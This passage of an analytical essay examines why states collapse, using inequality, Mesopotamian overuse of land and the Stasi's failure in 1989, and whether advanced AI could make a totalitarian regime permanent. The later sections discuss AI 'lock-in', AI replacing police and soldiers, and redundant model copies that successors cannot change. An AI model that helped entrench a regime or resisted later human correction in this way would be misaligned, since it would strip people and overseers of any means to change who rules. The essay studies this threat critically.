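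Kemp thinks inequality is the most important of these internal causes. According to NZCity, he calls it "the master variable behind crisis and collapse". In the interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, he says that elites extract more and more wealth from people and land. This causes corruption, infighting, poor health, environmental damage and bad decisions by a small group at the top. The society becomes a "hollowed-out shell" that a war, an epidemic or a change in climate can break.

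His examples include Çatalhöyük, a large settlement built in present-day Turkey about 9,000 years ago. For around a thousand years its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same diet. Then house sizes diverged. Economists estimate that inequality doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the settlement was empty.

The pattern is suggestive, but Çatalhöyük was not a state, and people may have left for other reasons. Wealth also tends to accumulate in settled societies, so researchers could find growing inequality before the end of almost any state, whatever ended it. To show that inequality caused these collapses, Kemp would need to compare them with societies where inequality grew as much but that did not collapse.

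If extraction does make states brittle, better information could either help or harm them. Suppose a farming family usually harvests 100 units of food and needs 60. A ruler who knows little about the land takes 20 units every year, so the family goes hungry if the harvest falls below 80. Better land records might encourage him to take 35, and the family would then go hungry if the harvest fell below 95. If he could also see each year's harvest, he could cut the tax to 10 when the harvest was only 70, leaving the family the 60 it needs. Information makes the family safer only if the ruler is willing to take less in a bad year.

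Mesopotamian officials seem to have overused the land. Scott describes how they made farmers plant more grain and shorten fallows, the periods when fields rest between crops. This raised revenue immediately but reduced later harvests. It was easiest to do close to the capital, where officials had the most control.

### Which causes of collapse information could remove

| Cause of collapse | What better information could do | What would remain |
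|---|---|---|
| Taxes that people cannot pay | Show who is in difficulty | A ruler may need the money anyway |
| Dishonest collectors | Reveal missing revenue | The ruler still needs someone to replace them |
| Exhausted or salty soil | Show falling yields early | Resting the land means less revenue now |
| Epidemics | Detect an outbreak sooner | Crowding and a lack of treatment |
| Invasion | Give warning of an attack | The state still needs an army |
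| Conspiracies | Identify the plotters | The people who run the surveillance may be plotting |
| A disputed succession | Reveal who supports each heir | The heirs still want the same throne |

Dishonest tax collection is probably the easiest of these to reduce, since a government can compare what people paid with what it received. Early rulers often could not control epidemics, because nobody knew what caused them. A modern government could do much more with the same warning of an outbreak, so the value of information also depends on medicine and transport.

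Repression can also make rulers worse at using what they know. A dictator who has imprisoned or killed many people has more to fear from losing power, so he may choose ministers for their loyalty rather than their ability. Any extra data would go to these less able ministers, who make more mistakes. Those mistakes create more opposition, which leads to more repression.

### The argument that AI could make a regime permanent

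Some writers expect advanced AI to remove causes of collapse that information alone cannot. They start from the claim that past dictatorships failed for reasons that future ones might avoid. Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) considers governments that try to control nearly every part of life. In a summary for Econlib (2005), he notes that Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual reasons such regimes fall.

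Caplan thinks a totalitarian state's survival depends mainly on succession. He argues that such a state has to learn from freer countries to keep up with them, but that this exposes its future leaders to ideas that weaken their commitment. In a later post for Econlib (2010), he argues that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to keep power. Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* adds that stable regimes attract cautious careerists, who eventually outnumber the true believers.

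On this account, a lack of information did not bring down the Soviet leadership. But Caplan's explanation leaves out the country's economic decline and its national independence movements. Hardliners did attempt a coup in August 1991, and it failed partly because some soldiers would not act against the crowds. North Korea is also a problem for his theory, because it has lasted longer than the Soviet Union, through two hereditary successions, and Kim Jong Un's schooling in Switzerland did not make him noticeably milder.

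AI could solve the problem of succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a sufficiently capable AI could preserve a set of goals and keep pursuing them after the people who chose them had died. They call this "lock-in". A written constitution can also outlive its founders, but later judges have to decide what it means in situations the founders never imagined. A regime could instead store an AI system that understood the founders' intentions in detail and consult it about new cases.

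Digital copies also make accidental changes very unlikely. Suppose a regime keeps three copies and regularly replaces any that differs from the other two. If each copy has a probability *p* of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that at least two do is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that a majority becomes corrupted is about one in 100 million. These figures assume the faults are independent, and copying does not correct mistakes in the original.

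A regime also needs people or machines to carry out its orders. Replacing officials, police and soldiers with AI systems that had the same goals would protect a regime more than surveillance alone, because people would lose the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. This would require AI that reliably does what its designers intended, in circumstances they could not test. If the founders' human successors could still change the AI's instructions, Caplan's problem would return. If they couldn't, it would be hard to say that any person still ruled.

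Finally, the regime must have no serious rivals. Finnveden and colleagues' strongest claim is that an institution could last for millions of years if it already had enough economic and military power to defeat any outside challenge. Caplan considers movement towards world government the main political danger. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His guess was 0.1% if the number of countries did not decrease, and 25% if only one remained.

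Very long survival requires an extremely low risk from all causes combined. A regime with a 0.5% risk of collapse each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance, it needs an annual risk of about 0.07%, and an even chance of lasting a million years requires an annual risk below one in a million. Removing the risks from rebellion and succession would not be enough for either if war or technical failure still posed a risk of one in a thousand a year.

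Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in would be feasible, and say much less about how likely it is. Their work filled a gap, since a proponent of the idea had earlier called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no detailed technical report behind it (Cold Takes, *Weak point in “most important century”*). But a theoretical argument is still much weaker evidence than a regime that has survived.

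### East Germany's fall

East Germany's collapse shows that extensive information can do little for a regime that still depends on people. The Stasi's surviving files fill about 111 kilometres of shelves. In June 1989 the Stasi counted around 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 active members, and considered some 60 of those members the hard core. It also had informers among the founders of the new political parties that year.

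On 31 August 1989 the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, asked his officers whether the country was about to see another uprising like the one in June 1953, which Soviet troops had crushed. One colonel assured him it would not happen, because preventing it was the Stasi's job. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the Stasi's list of 60 organisers was not much use against a crowd of that size. The police had prepared for violence but stood back. Within five weeks the government had replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, and opened the Berlin Wall.

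Some of the warnings had reached the top. Honecker later said he had paid little attention to the Stasi's reports because they resembled what he could find in the Western media. The government also knew by the end of October that it was close to insolvency. Its chief planner reported that just stopping the growth of foreign debt would require cutting living standards by 25% to 30% the following year, and that this would make the country ungovernable. Better information could not have given the leaders an acceptable way out.

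The regime had also lost its protector, since Gorbachev was unwilling to send in Soviet troops. China's government faced huge protests in the same year, ordered the army to fire on civilians in Beijing, and survived. The two governments differed more in their willingness and ability to use force than in how much they knew.

The Stasi may still have prolonged the regime. East Germany had no uprising on the scale of 1953 for the next 36 years, though the fear of Soviet tanks could explain that too. AI could have read all of the Stasi's files and perhaps predicted the marches better. But to change the outcome in Leipzig, the government would have needed forces prepared to shoot, which is why autonomous weapons matter so much to the argument about permanent regimes.

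### The danger of depending on a single system

A regime that relied on one AI system for surveillance, administration and policing would face new risks, such as opponents breaking into the system. In 2021 hackers opposed to Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, copied the interior ministry's passport database and police records, including recordings of tapped telephone calls. They used the data to expose police officers and alleged informers. Lukashenko survived the breach, but a similar one would be more dangerous to a regime with automated police if hackers could give orders as well as read files.

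Insiders may be more dangerous because they already have access. In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed the country's dictator, Park Chung-hee. Park's surveillance services had not protected him from the people who ran them. Chun Doo-hwan, who ran military security, led the investigation, used that position to seize control of the army, and became president the next year. South Korea remained under authoritarian rule until the late 1980s, so power stayed concentrated even though it changed hands.

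Chun needed the support of other officers, but someone who controlled an automated army's instructions might need only a few technicians, or nobody. Finnveden and colleagues' system of matching copies would not prevent this if that person could change every copy.

The system could also be wrong everywhere at once. Suppose a country has 100 districts, and each year every district has a 1% chance of a disastrous decision about its food supply. If local officials decide independently, about one district fails each year and the other 99 can help it. If the same model decides for all of them, decades may pass without a failure, but then every district fails in the same year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the country is far more likely to collapse in the second.

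In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, disrupting airlines and hospitals within hours. Engineers could repair the machines because the fault was obvious. A subtle error in a model that allocated food or judged people's loyalty might go unnoticed for much longer, especially if officials were afraid to report it.

A ruler could reduce this risk by using systems from different developers and letting districts make some decisions. But the people who ran those systems and districts would then have some power of their own.
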